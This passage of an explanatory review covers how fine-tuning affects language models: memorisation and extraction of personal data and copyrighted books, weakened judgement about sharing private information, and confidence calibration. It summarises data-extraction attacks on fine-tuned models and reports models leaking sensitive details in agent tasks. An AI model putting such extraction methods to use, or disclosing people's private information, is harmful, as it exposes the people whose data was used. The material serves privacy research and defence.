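For example, a customer's message might have a probability of one in a billion under the original model and one in a million after fine-tuning. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a ratio of 0.001. The probability of a similar message from outside the archive might rise from one in a billion to only one in 100 million, giving a ratio of 0.1. With a threshold of 0.01, the tester would correctly conclude that the first message was in the archive and the second was not.

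The fact that a text was in the training data can itself be sensitive, for instance if the data came from a cancer clinic. But to test for membership, the tester must already have the text. In extraction, the model produces text the tester didn't know, such as a phone number.

Researchers often plant invented strings, called canaries, in the training data, so that they know exactly what the model saw and how often. They can then rank the planted string among all the strings it could have been. With $N$ possible strings, its exposure is

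$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 N - \log_2(\text{rank})$$

A six-digit number has a million possible values. If the model ranks the planted value as the most likely, its exposure is $\log_2 10^6 \approx 20$, and a tester can reliably extract it. Exposure is about 10 if the planted value ranks 1,000th and 1 if it ranks in the middle.

### Memorisation can grow while validation loss looks healthy

Developers usually decide when to stop training by the validation loss, which is the loss on text held out from training. When it starts to rise, the model is overfitting. In *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods*, Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues (2022) showed that waiting for this rise is too late to protect privacy. They fine-tuned GPT-2 for 20 epochs and ran a membership test after each one. For part of the training, the validation loss stayed level while the test identified more and more training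 texts.

They also planted 50 copies of a six-digit number among emails from the energy company Enron. After full fine-tuning, the number's exposure was 1.4, which corresponds to a rank of about 370,000. When they trained only the output layer, its exposure was 10.8, or a rank of about 570. So training fewer weights doesn't always reduce memorisation.

In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in newer models. Memorisation of sensitive details rose until the models had trained for about ten times as many epochs as they took to reach their lowest validation loss, then levelled off. Stopping at the lowest validation loss prevented much, but not all, of the memorisation. It helped least with student essays that happened to contain names and phone numbers, where memorisation rose from the start.

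This happens because validation loss mostly reflects the ordinary text. To show this, the researchers hid 20 random four-digit numbers in a training set of 2,000 examples. The model memorised the numbers far more strongly than when it trained on those 20 examples alone. Training on the ordinary examples kept improving the validation loss for several more epochs, and the model saw the numbers again in each one. Smaller datasets and higher learning rates also increased memorisation. Fine-tuning on a few thousand support chats with phone numbers scattered through them therefore looks risky.

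### How many repetitions it takes

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each between 1 and 50 times, in the training data of four small models. Llama-3.2-1B revealed 16% of those planted five times, 64% of those planted ten times and 95% of those planted 20 times. Gemma-3-1B revealed only 8% of those planted 20 times, but 62% of those planted 50 times.

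Each frequency group contained different canaries, so the researchers also ran a version on Gemma-2-2B in which the same 50 canaries appeared at every frequency:

| Copies in the training data | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canaries extracted | 0% | 36% | 90% | 95% | 98% |

This is strong evidence that repetition itself causes leakage, but the exact thresholds probably don't carry over to a support archive. The canary examples trained the models to fill in a missing private detail, which is the same task the test measured. Training also ran for three epochs, so a canary with ten copies appeared 30 times.

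Membership scores poorly predicted which canaries would leak. One recent membership test had separated training examples from others almost perfectly in several models. When Noor and colleagues used it to predict which training canaries a model would reveal, it scored 0.54, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found a much weaker link between frequency and memorisation in real hospital records. How often a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only at a learning rate about ten times as high. The two results are compatible because Noor and colleagues changed only the number of copies, whereas names in real records also differ in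 where they appear and whether they help with the task. The most frequent details in an archive may therefore not be the ones that leak, even though repeating a detail makes a leak more likely.

### Names that appear only in the inputs

Szep and colleagues tested whether a model would reveal personal data, in this case people's names, that appeared only in its fine-tuning inputs and never in the target responses. They fine-tuned the model to write follow-up plans from 26,306 private German discharge summaries. They then gave it the text leading up to a name in the records and counted how often it completed the name correctly.

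After fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-1B assigned much higher probabilities to the names and repeated certain names more often, but it didn't clearly expose more people. When the prompt also included the first letter of the name, correct completions rose from 25 to 91 in one run, but covered 15 different names both before and after. Over repeated runs, the fine-tuned model averaged 46 correct completions of 14 different names. Because the records were private, the original model presumably guessed its 15 names from the surrounding text, so a correct completion isn't necessarily evidence of a leak.

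The results also varied with the model and the data:

- **Model size.** Fine-tuning raised the number of different names from 12 to 19 in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but lowered it from 41 to 29 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 44 to 36 in Gemma-3-12B.
- **Task and dataset.** On 2,553 pathology reports, where the task was to extract medical facts, the model completed no names before or after training. The researchers attribute the lower leakage to the small dataset and its sparse personal data.
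- **Language.** In synthetic financial documents, English and Spanish names leaked more often than German, Italian and Swedish ones, typically by 2 to 4 percentage points.

### Reconstructing a patient's details

Personal data in the responses is at greater risk, because SFT directly trains the model to produce it. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) took real medical and legal questions from Reddit and gave the people who asked them invented identities. They then extended each exchange with tasks that needed personal details, such as editing an email to a doctor. The same person could appear in several conversations.

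After full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers tried to recover each person's city, email address and date of birth. An attempt succeeded if the right answer was among the model's 50 best guesses. The table shows success rates on the medical data before and after fine-tuning.

| What the attacker knows | City | Email address | Date of birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 11.1% → 15.7% | 7.9% → 15.9% | 0% → 0.2% |
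| Name and the record, without personal details | 8.0% → 22.6% | 9.0% → 20.8% | 0% → 2.6% |

The results after fine-tuning need to be compared with those before, because some personal details are easy to guess. The identities were invented, so the original model could only guess, but an email address often follows from a name and many people live in large cities. In the legal data, the original model already had the right city among its 50 guesses 30% of the time, so the rise to 36% after fine-tuning points to a much smaller leak than 36% alone would suggest.

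An attacker also wouldn't know which of the 50 guesses was right. When the attacker had only a name, the right email address was among the top five guesses 4.6% of the time, up from 2.5%. The attack is more effective with partial knowledge, which a former employee or a relative might well have.

The problem extends beyond small open models. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned Gemini-2.5-Flash on the medical data, then tried to extract people's email addresses knowing only their names. The right address was among the model's 50 guesses 13.2% of the time, up from 5.5% before fine-tuning.

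Larger models leaked more in this study. Fine-tuning changed the top-five success rate for email addresses by −0.6 percentage points in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, +4.8 in the 7-billion one and +13.8 in the 14-billion one. The pattern in the hospital records was the opposite. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent effect of size when they stopped training each model at its lowest validation loss, and the order of the models could change with the learning rate. A claim that larger models leak more is therefore hard to interpret without the training settings.

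### Books that chat models had stopped reproducing

The leak of pretraining text can be much larger. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, as a writing assistant might. They tested the models on 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. In extreme cases, the models reproduced 85% to 90% of a book, including single passages of more than 460 words.

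Those percentages count every word of the book that falls in a matching run of at least five words, in any of 100 responses per excerpt. The averages are lower:

| Condition | Average share of the book covered |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o before fine-tuning | 7.4% |
| Fine-tuned models' text compared with an unrelated book | 11.1% |
| Fine-tuned on other books by the same author | 35.2% |
| Fine-tuned on Haruki Murakami, tested on other authors | 48.5% |

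The last two rows cover different books, so they don't show that training on a different author works better. Both results are far above the second row, which is the level to expect by chance. But 77% of the covered words in the Murakami experiment were in runs of only five to nine words. Runs of at least 50 words made up roughly 3% of the average book, though the share was much higher for a few titles, such as 69% of *Coraline* with GPT-4o. The models also tended to reproduce more of a book if it had more ratings on the review site Goodreads (a rank correlation of 0.70), so the results for bestsellers are weak evidence of what would happen with an obscure novel or a private person's web page.

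Training on Murakami taught the models nothing about the wording of other authors' books, so that wording must have come from earlier training. In control experiments, five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors gave similar results, as did training on Virginia Woolf's out-of-copyright novels and testing on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Training on synthetic stories instead raised coverage only slightly, and the models produced almost no long passages.

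Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes a model reveal memorised text when the fine-tuning data overlaps with the pretraining data. This is plausible, but machine-written stories also differ from Woolf in style and complexity, which could explain the result instead. Fine-tuning on a literary novel published after the models' pretraining would help distinguish the two explanations. If Liu and colleagues are right, fine-tuning on support chats that no vendor has seen before should make a model reveal very little memorised text.

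Post-training hid most of the text that Llama-3.1-405B had memorised but did not erase it. Meta released both the base and the chat version, so the two can be compared. The base model reproduced up to 92% of a book. Post-training cut the share reproduced to between 10.5% and 24.5% on the books tested, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised it again to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Early fine-tuning hid old facts in a similar way in the experiments on invented people.

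Fine-tuning can also make a model reveal personal data from earlier training. In *The Janus Interface*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2023) reported that GPT-3.5 Turbo, after being deliberately fine-tuned on ten examples, gave nearly 70% of the email addresses they tested. Email addresses are partly guessable, so attributing such a result to memorisation requires a control model that never saw them.

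In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) added the same trained LoRA matrices to two versions of GPT-2 Medium. Recovery of 100 target email addresses rose from 42% to 63% in the version that had once learned them, but stayed at 13% in the version that had never seen them. The gain therefore depended on earlier exposure. It shrank sharply when the researchers paired names with random strings, so the method seems to need some regularity in the data. These were deliberate attacks on small models, and they don't show that ordinary fine-tuning would reveal personal data by accident.

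### What the remedies cost

The most direct way to protect fine-tuning data is to remove the personal details first. Furukawa and Oprea did this with an automatic tool, and general measures of response quality fell only slightly. But the model learned to write placeholders. On tasks that needed personal details, only 64% of its medical responses and 85% of its legal ones contained no placeholders, compared with 100% before. The tool also missed nearly half of the mentions of locations. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that removing identifiers reduces leakage but doesn't necessarily eliminate it.

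Deduplication (deleting repeated records) takes very little effort. The canary results suggest that it could help a great deal, since extraction on Gemma-2-2B was 90% with ten copies and 0% with one. However, those copies were identical. If a customer gives the same phone number in ten different chats, a deduplication tool would miss the repetition unless it searched for repeated details as well as repeated messages. Training for extra epochs also repeats every record that remains.

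Differential privacy changes the training itself. It limits how much each example can contribute to an update and then adds random noise. For any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example, and any set of possible trained models $S$, it guarantees that

$$P(\text{model from } D \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(\text{model from } D' \in S) + \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. With $\varepsilon = 5$, Noor and colleagues extracted no canaries in 9,600 attempts, even at 50 copies. Limiting the contributions without adding noise was unreliable, and at 50 copies it raised extraction in Gemma-3-1B from 62% to 83%.

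The formal guarantee is much weaker than this result. It still allows one example to change a probability by a factor of $e^5 \approx 148$. For a detail that appears in ten examples, the factor grows to $e^{50}$, so the guarantee gives no protection. The zero result therefore applies only to these attacks, and a stronger attack might do better.

Adding noise also reduced accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 79% to 47% for Llama-3.2-1B and from 87% to 74% for Gemma-2-2B. Noor and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of epochs with and without noise. Private training often needs different settings, so careful tuning might make the drop smaller.

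Szep and colleagues compared differential privacy with two remedies applied after fine-tuning: unlearning, which trains the model to make chosen names less likely, and DPO on pairs in which the preferred text had the personal data masked. The table gives averages over repeated runs of Llama-3.2-1B on the discharge summaries. The task score measures similarity to the real follow-up plans.

| Method | Task score | Correct name completions | Different names |
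|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 0.719 | 46 | 14 |
| Differential privacy | 0.701 | 27 | 13 |
| Unlearning | 0.700 | 29 | 14 |
| DPO | 0.721 | 31 | 13 |

All three remedies reduced the number of completions by about a third or more, but the number of different names hardly changed. That isn't surprising if most of those names were guessable. A fourth remedy, a penalty on names during training, made the problem much worse, and the model completed names correctly 6,841 times in a single run.

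DPO was far more effective in Llama-3.1-8B, cutting the number of different names from 29 to 3, while the task score fell from 0.739 to 0.701. The original model had produced 41, so DPO must have taught the model to withhold even names it could guess. Post-training hid the books in Llama-3.1-405B in a similar way, and later fine-tuning might undo DPO's effect as it did there.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues propose a more selective penalty. They split the data in half, train a reference model on one half, and then train the final model on the other. The penalty applies only to tokens to which the final model assigns a much higher probability than the reference model does. It therefore discourages memorising one customer's phone number without penalising patterns found in both halves, such as how to phrase an apology. In their tests, this removed most of the memorisation with little loss of performance.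 Differential privacy reduced memorisation to nearly the level of an untrained model, but only by losing most of the performance gained from fine-tuning. The drawbacks of the selective penalty are that the final model learns from only half the data and that the method carries no formal guarantee.

Another method, Goldfish loss, leaves random tokens out of the training loss. According to *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026), it reduces word-for-word memorisation but has no formal guarantee either. Goldfish loss made little difference in the comparison by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues.

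Cleaning or protecting the fine-tuning data cannot remove what a vendor's model already memorised in pretraining. Output filters help somewhat, and Gemini's blocked some of the book passages. In Li and colleagues' experiment, unlearning made the email addresses harder to recover later, but the model still directly gave 71% of them after mild unlearning and 32% after stronger unlearning.

The retailer has the most control over its own archive. It could delete repeated chats and replace real names and numbers with invented ones instead of placeholders, so that the model still learns to use a customer's details. Before training, it could also plant a few invented phone numbers in the archive, each appearing as often as a regular customer's number, and later check whether the model reveals them.

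## Can fine-tuning weaken a model's judgement about sharing personal information?

A model can reveal personal information it never memorised if it can read that information while it works. Suppose the retailer's fine-tuned model also helps staff with their email and can see their calendars. One employee has a hospital appointment about her high blood pressure that clashes with a meeting. The model should mention her blood pressure if she asks it to write to her new doctor, but if she asks it to move the meeting, it should tell her colleague only that she is busy.

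The health detail is the same in both cases, so a list of forbidden topics isn't enough to distinguish them. Nissenbaum (2004) argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* that privacy depends on whether the movement of information fits the norms of its setting. Nissenbaum's later *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) lists five things these norms refer to: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is passed on (the "transmission principle", such as medical confidentiality). Changing the recipient from a doctor to a colleague is enough to break the norm.

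### Asking a model and watching it act

Goel and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning damages this kind of judgement, using two existing benchmarks.

The first comes from *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024), which has 493 scenarios in which an AI agent has read something private and is about to send a message. In one, the agent is helping John email his manager and has learned that John is talking to other companies about a new job. Researchers can ask the model whether it is acceptable to include the private information, and the right answer is always "No". They can also have the model write the message, then check whether it leaks the information.

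The two measures often disagree:

| Model | Correct answers to the question | Messages that leak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.6% | 26.4% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99.8% | 38.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 31.4% | 21.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, told to protect privacy | 71.8% | 20.5% |

The prompt that Goel and colleagues published for PrivacyLens only asks the model whether sharing the information is acceptable, with "(A)" for yes and "(B)" for no. A lower score in their results means that the model approves of more improper sharing, but it may not leak more. An instruction to protect privacy raised Llama's accuracy on such questions by 40 percentage points and barely changed how often it leaked.

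The second benchmark, *CIMemories*, does have the model write messages. Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) invented users with an average of 147 stored facts each, and asked models to write to people such as a doctor or a financial adviser on a user's behalf. For example, a user's mild hypertension belongs in the message to the doctor, and his income in the one to the adviser. The "violation" score is the share of sensitive facts that the model ever reveals in a task where it shouldn't, and "completeness" is the share of necessary facts that it includes. Both scores are needed because a model that reveals nothing would have no violations but would also leave out every necessary fact.

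Models reveal sensitive facts on this test even without further fine-tuning. GPT-5 revealed 9.6% of them over 40 tasks, and 25.1% when it attempted each task five times. GPT-4o had a violation score of 14.8%, lower than GPT-5's 25.1%, but it included only 44% of the necessary facts.

Goel and colleagues used a reduced version, with 100 scenarios and no completeness score. A small model, GPT-5-nano, labelled which facts were improper to share and judged the responses. They may have needed new labels because much of the public dataset has none, according to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026).

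### An assistant that stops asking

For the main experiment, Goel and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write two responses to each of 3,000 office tasks, such as scheduling and finding documents. The cautious response asks before using information from elsewhere, while the proactive one uses any information the assistant can access. For example, when a user asks about her last appointment, both responses give the doctor, date and time. The proactive one adds that she had been discussing her back pain and offers articles about it.

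They then fine-tuned six chat models on each set of responses. The table shows accuracy on PrivacyLens.

| Model | Original | After cautious data | After proactive data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.1% | 91.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.5% | 82.0% | 50.5% |
| GPT-4o | 95.3% | 79.3% | 11.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.2% | 82.6% | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.5% | 65.8% | 39.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 72.4% | 62.0% | 24.6% |

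Goel and colleagues report an average relative loss of 70.2% for the proactive models and under 1.5% for the cautious ones. The first figure roughly matches the table, but the second doesn't. Three of the cautious models lost 10 to 16 percentage points, and the average relative loss for all six cautious models is about 7.5%. So further training did some harm even when the responses were cautious. The proactive models still scored 55 points lower than the cautious ones on average, a very large effect for a difference in response style.

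Random answers would score about 50%, well above the lowest scores, which the paper describes as near random. GPT-4o-mini scored 1.6%, approving almost everything. It may have stopped recognising the norms, or it may have learned to say yes whenever somebody asks if an action is acceptable. The study didn't include permission questions unrelated to privacy, which would help to separate these explanations.

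CIMemories is better evidence of actual leaks, because a habit of answering "yes" can't explain what a model puts in a message. The average relative loss on CIMemories was about 15%, far smaller than on PrivacyLens. In one case, a user whose professional licence was suspended wanted to ask her team lead for a different project. The original GPT-4.1 mentioned changes to her schedule, while the proactive version mentioned her "licensing situation" and her performance in a certification. About three-quarters of the proactive version's leaks were more routine, involving stored identifiers that the task didn't need, usually a home address. The rest were medical or legal details.

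### How close the training is to the test

Goel and colleagues say that the proactive data contains no explicit privacy violations. Yet they prompted GPT-4o-mini to write a reply that seems helpful but "crosses boundaries", using the user's history or other apps, and to name the privacy norm that the reply broke. The proactive models therefore learned something close to the behaviour that the benchmarks test.

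In the back-pain example, the assistant tells the user about her own health, whereas the tests are about telling other people, so the behaviour isn't quite the same. Training on the first still led to the second, which is a useful warning for anybody who trains agents to act without asking. But this happened after training on examples of boundary-crossing, which most helpful data doesn't contain.

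Removing the worst responses might not have solved the problem. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that synthetic data for agents can pass on a tendency from the prompt used to generate it, even after researchers filter out the bad actions.

### Support chats, sympathy and code

The existing conversation datasets are a fairer test of ordinary fine-tuning because nobody wrote them to cross boundaries. Goel and colleagues trained two models on 3,000 examples from each dataset for one epoch. The table shows the relative change in PrivacyLens accuracy.

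| Training data | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic dialogues | −24.3% | −20.4% |
| The same, with irrelevant demographic details about the user | −33.3% | −22.1% |
| The same, with demographic and financial details | −28.5% | −24.2% |
| Customer support on Twitter | −17.1% | −18.9% |
| Code with debugging output | −20.2% | −18.8% |

Grade-school maths problems (GSM8K) caused no measurable loss.

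These changes are relative to the starting score. GPT-4o-mini began at 84.2%, so a 17.1% drop is 14.4 percentage points. Training on support chats left it at about 69.8%, and its wrong answers nearly doubled, from 16% to 30%.

The maths problems are a weak control because they differ from support chats in almost every respect. The cautious office data is a closer comparison, since it also consists of an assistant talking to a user. For GPT-4o-mini, the cautious data caused a relative loss of only 1.9%, compared with 17.1% from support chats. The losses were closer for GPT-4.1-mini, at 14.2% and 18.9%, so much of that model's loss may come from further training on assistant dialogue of any kind.

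The debugging result is the strangest because the code involves no people. The researchers had a model rewrite Python solutions to print or log every variable. They suggest that models fine-tuned on this code learned to treat any information they could access as open to share. That is possible, but the researchers report no control fine-tune on the same code without the logging, so some other feature of the code could be responsible.

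There seems to be no independent replication yet, and related studies have mixed results. In *Decomposed Trust* (2025), fine-tuning Llama-2 models on tasks sometimes raised and sometimes lowered how often they repeated personal data from earlier in the conversation. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, Choudhari and Singh trained small chat models on 5,000 real message pairs from booking support. When the data contained personal details, the models sometimes produced sensitive identifiers in reply to philosophical questions. This is close to the retailer's situation, but the identifiers presumably came from the training data, so the result partly reflects memorisation.

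### Whether only privacy suffers

A model that had become worse at everything would also fail at contextual privacy, so Goel and colleagues tested the models trained on support chats and empathetic dialogues on two other benchmarks. Scores on AgentHarm, which covers harmful agent tasks, changed by at most 2%. Scores on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, held steady or improved.

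The CommonSenseQA result makes a general collapse unlikely and suggests that the models could still answer with a letter, but it doesn't rule out a narrower loss of capability. PrivacyLens requires the model to read a long record of tool use, while CommonSenseQA questions are short. Even without fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 88.8% to 31.4% when Shao and colleagues replaced one-line descriptions with the full records. Fine-tuning that made a model slightly worse at following long records could therefore lower its accuracy on PrivacyLens but not on CommonSenseQA. Testing the models on equally long records without private information would show whether this happened.

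Fine-tuning made other models less likely to refuse harmful requests. Choudhari and Singh found that strong refusals of such requests fell from 42.6% to below 10% after training on booking support. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025), training on harmless-looking agent data also made models more likely to carry out harmful tasks. One epoch of fine-tuning may typically weaken only privacy judgement in OpenAI's models, but that pattern doesn't hold for all models.

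### What changes in the late layers

To find out which layers produce the change, Goel and colleagues compared the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its proactive version on 50 PrivacyLens scenarios. They used the "logit lens", which turns the model's internal state at each layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. In the original model, the safe and leaky answers were about equally likely until the late layers, where the safe one became more likely. In the proactive model, they stayed about equally likely for most of the network, and the leaky one became more likely at the end.

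The researchers also computed a "privacy direction" in each model, the average difference between activations for safe and leaky responses. The two models' directions diverged sharply from about layer 25 of 32. In the final layer their cosine similarity was −0.75, so they pointed in roughly opposite directions. A direction computed the same way for common-sense questions hardly changed.

Fifty scenarios are probably enough to show that a change this large is real, because noise from a small sample would pull the similarity towards zero and is very unlikely to produce −0.75. The bigger limitation is that the experiment used only one 8-billion-parameter model, trained for ten epochs on the proactive data. The result is weak evidence about what one epoch of support chats does to GPT-4o-mini.

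I think the evidence does not fully support Goel and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning overwrote the privacy norms. A model's late layers finalize its output, and this model's answers about privacy had reversed while its common-sense answers presumably had not. Much the same pattern would appear if the model still represented the norm but no longer acted on it.

A model can leak private information even when its activations distinguish proper from improper sharing. In *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026) trained probes on four chat models, and the probes separated the two almost perfectly on the researchers' own examples. Yet Llama-3.1-8B leaked private information in 42.5% of 200 role-play scenarios, half of which allowed sharing. Adjusting its activations along three directions, for the type of information, the recipient and the transmission principle,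 cut this to 5% without retraining. A single direction did no better than chance on an outside benchmark, so the one direction that Goel and colleagues tracked may capture only part of what a model represents about privacy.

Running such probes on a model before and after fine-tuning, as the HotpotQA experiment did for abstention, would help decide between the two readings. If the norm survives fine-tuning, a small repair might work here too.

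Goel and colleagues found no significant loss on either benchmark when they put 32 to 256 examples of proactive assistance into the prompt of a model they had not fine-tuned. They take this as evidence that the damage requires a change to the weights. That seems reasonable, although the fine-tuned models had learned from many more examples (3,000).

### Reducing the damage

Goel and colleagues scored each empathetic dialogue by how far it pushed a model's activations away from the privacy direction, deleted the worst 10%, and trained again. The relative loss on PrivacyLens shrank from 24.3% to 14.9% for GPT-4o-mini and from 20.4% to 11.1% for GPT-4.1-mini. The privacy direction came from PrivacyLens scenarios, so the filter may work less well on other tests. They also didn't compare it with deleting a random 10%.

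The worst examples tended to be personal and emotional. One from the support data was a customer's complaint that parcels kept going to the wrong house, while a dry exchange about icons on a watch scored much better. A retailer that applied this filter might have to delete some of its most typical chats.

Mixing in cautious examples only partly offset the damage. When 10% of the office data was cautious, GPT-4o-mini's relative loss in accuracy fell from 98.1% to 92.6%. When half was cautious, the loss fell to 65.0%, which left accuracy at only about 29%. The milder damage from support chats might be easier to offset, but the researchers did not test that.

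Training can also improve this judgement directly. In *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), reinforcement learning on about 700 synthetic examples substantially reduced improper disclosure on PrivacyLens while the model remained useful. Another method, from *It Takes Two* (2026), cut a small Qwen model's violations on CIMemories from about 26% to under 5% after 48 tasks. Neither result shows that such training would repair a model damaged by support chats, but a short final stage of this kind would be easy to try.

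To see whether it worked, the retailer should check what the model sends rather than ask it what is acceptable to send. AgentCIBench, introduced in *Capable but Careless* (2026), generates tasks that span several apps and include some information the agent should share and some it should withhold. It checks whether the agent finishes the task and whether it leaks what it should withhold.

The retailer can also avoid relying on the model's judgement by limiting what it can read. To move a meeting, the model needs to know when the employee is free, but not why she is busy. Withholding unnecessary details doesn't have to make the model less useful. *SPILLage* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, found that removing irrelevant personal details from users' requests raised the agents' success rate by up to 17.9%.

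## Does a model's confidence still match its accuracy after fine-tuning?

Suppose the retailer wants to send replies straight to customers when its model is at least 90% confident and have staff check the rest. This works only if about nine in ten of those confident replies are right. Even if the original model met that standard, the fine-tuned model may not, because fine-tuning can change confidence or accuracy without an equal change in the other.

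### Three kinds of confidence

The measure of confidence that takes the least computation is the probability the model gives to the tokens of its answer. This works well for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. In longer answers, it mixes confidence in the fact with confidence in the wording, because the model divides probability between phrasings such as "It arrives on Tuesday" and "You'll have it by Tuesday".

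Measuring confidence by agreement among sampled answers avoids this problem. The developer asks the model the same question many times, groups the answers by meaning, and uses the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of 50 answers are Tuesday, the model's confidence in Tuesday is 70%.

The developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, but the stated number is generated text and may not agree with the other two measures.

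### Calibration and ranking

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a model gives 50 answers with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 70% of them right, then gives another 50 with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 60% right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0. Each group contains half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

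If all 100 answers instead had a confidence of 0.65, the ECE would fall to zero because 65 of them are right, but the scores would no longer help staff decide which replies to check. For that, staff need scores that rank answers well, giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A common measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. AUROC is about 0.55 in the first case and exactly 0.5, the same as random guessing, in the second.

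### Why SFT tends to cause overconfidence

The supervised fine-tuning loss on an answer is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives it. At $p = 0.6$ the answer is already the model's most likely choice, but the loss is still 0.51. Raising $p$ to 0.9 cuts the loss to 0.11, and raising it to 0.99 cuts it to 0.01. Training therefore keeps pushing confidence up after accuracy on the training examples can no longer improve.

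On new questions, the same loss is higher when the model is overconfident. If the model is right 70% of the time on two-option questions, its average loss is 0.61 at a confidence of 0.7 and 0.76 at a confidence of 0.9. Overconfidence comes from training repeatedly on the same examples. Their answers never vary, so the loss on each example is lowest at a confidence of 1.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) use this property of the loss to explain why base models are usually well calibrated in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. If a model were right only 60% of the time when it was 70% confident, lowering its confidence would reduce its loss, and pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement. To estimate confidence, they sampled 50 answers to each question and measured how often the answers agreed. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered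 directly, while many chat models were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the version trained only with SFT stayed better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO.

SFT sometimes does more harm. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) trained Llama, Gemma and Mistral models on the Tülu 3 instruction data, and calibration on the MMLU exam got worse. This result is compatible with that of Nakkiran and colleagues, who measured agreement on open questions rather than the probabilities of answer letters.

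### Familiar examples make models overconfident

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, tested which training examples damage calibration. They started from finished chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, so the study directly tests downstream fine-tuning. They used the SliCK procedure described earlier to sort the questions in OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science dataset, into known and unknown. They built six training sets of equal size, ranging from all unknown questions to all known ones.

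Llama3-8B's accuracy showed no clear trend across the six sets, but its ECE rose as the share of known questions grew. Replacing a fifth of the unknown questions with known ones was enough to make calibration worse. The pattern also appeared on two datasets not used for training, in three other models, and with full fine-tuning as well as LoRA.

The training curves fit the explanation based on the loss. With known questions, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising. By step 600, average confidence was above 85% for both right and wrong answers. With unknown questions, confidence and accuracy rose together, and confidence was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.77 for known questions.

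Unknown questions probably differ from known ones in other ways too. More of them may be ambiguous or have wrong reference answers, which alone would discourage high confidence. The main comparisons are also between fine-tuned models, so they show which data is worse for calibration but not how much each model's calibration changed from before fine-tuning.

Deleting familiar examples does not reliably improve calibration. Removing a quarter of them improved it on ARC-Challenge, another set of science questions, but worsened it on OpenBookQA.

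### Do unknown facts help or harm?

This result is compatible with earlier experiments, which found that learning unknown facts makes a model answer wrongly about old ones. Those experiments measured accuracy, whereas calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If accuracy and confidence on old facts both fall from 90% to 60%, the model loses a third of its right answers, but its confidence still matches its accuracy.

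The same habit can produce both results. Kang and colleagues described a blind guess that puts about 25% probability on each of four letters. That guess is well calibrated, because it is right a quarter of the time. But if the model has to write an answer, it picks one letter and presents it as fact. The reply doesn't show that the model was guessing, though token probabilities or repeated sampling would.

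Training length also matters. Gekhman and colleagues found that the harm came late, once the model had memorised the unknown facts, while the curves from Wang, Shi and colleagues cover a phase when accuracy was still rising. If training continued until the model had memorised every unknown answer, the loss would push its confidence in those answers towards 1 too, and the benefit for calibration would probably disappear.

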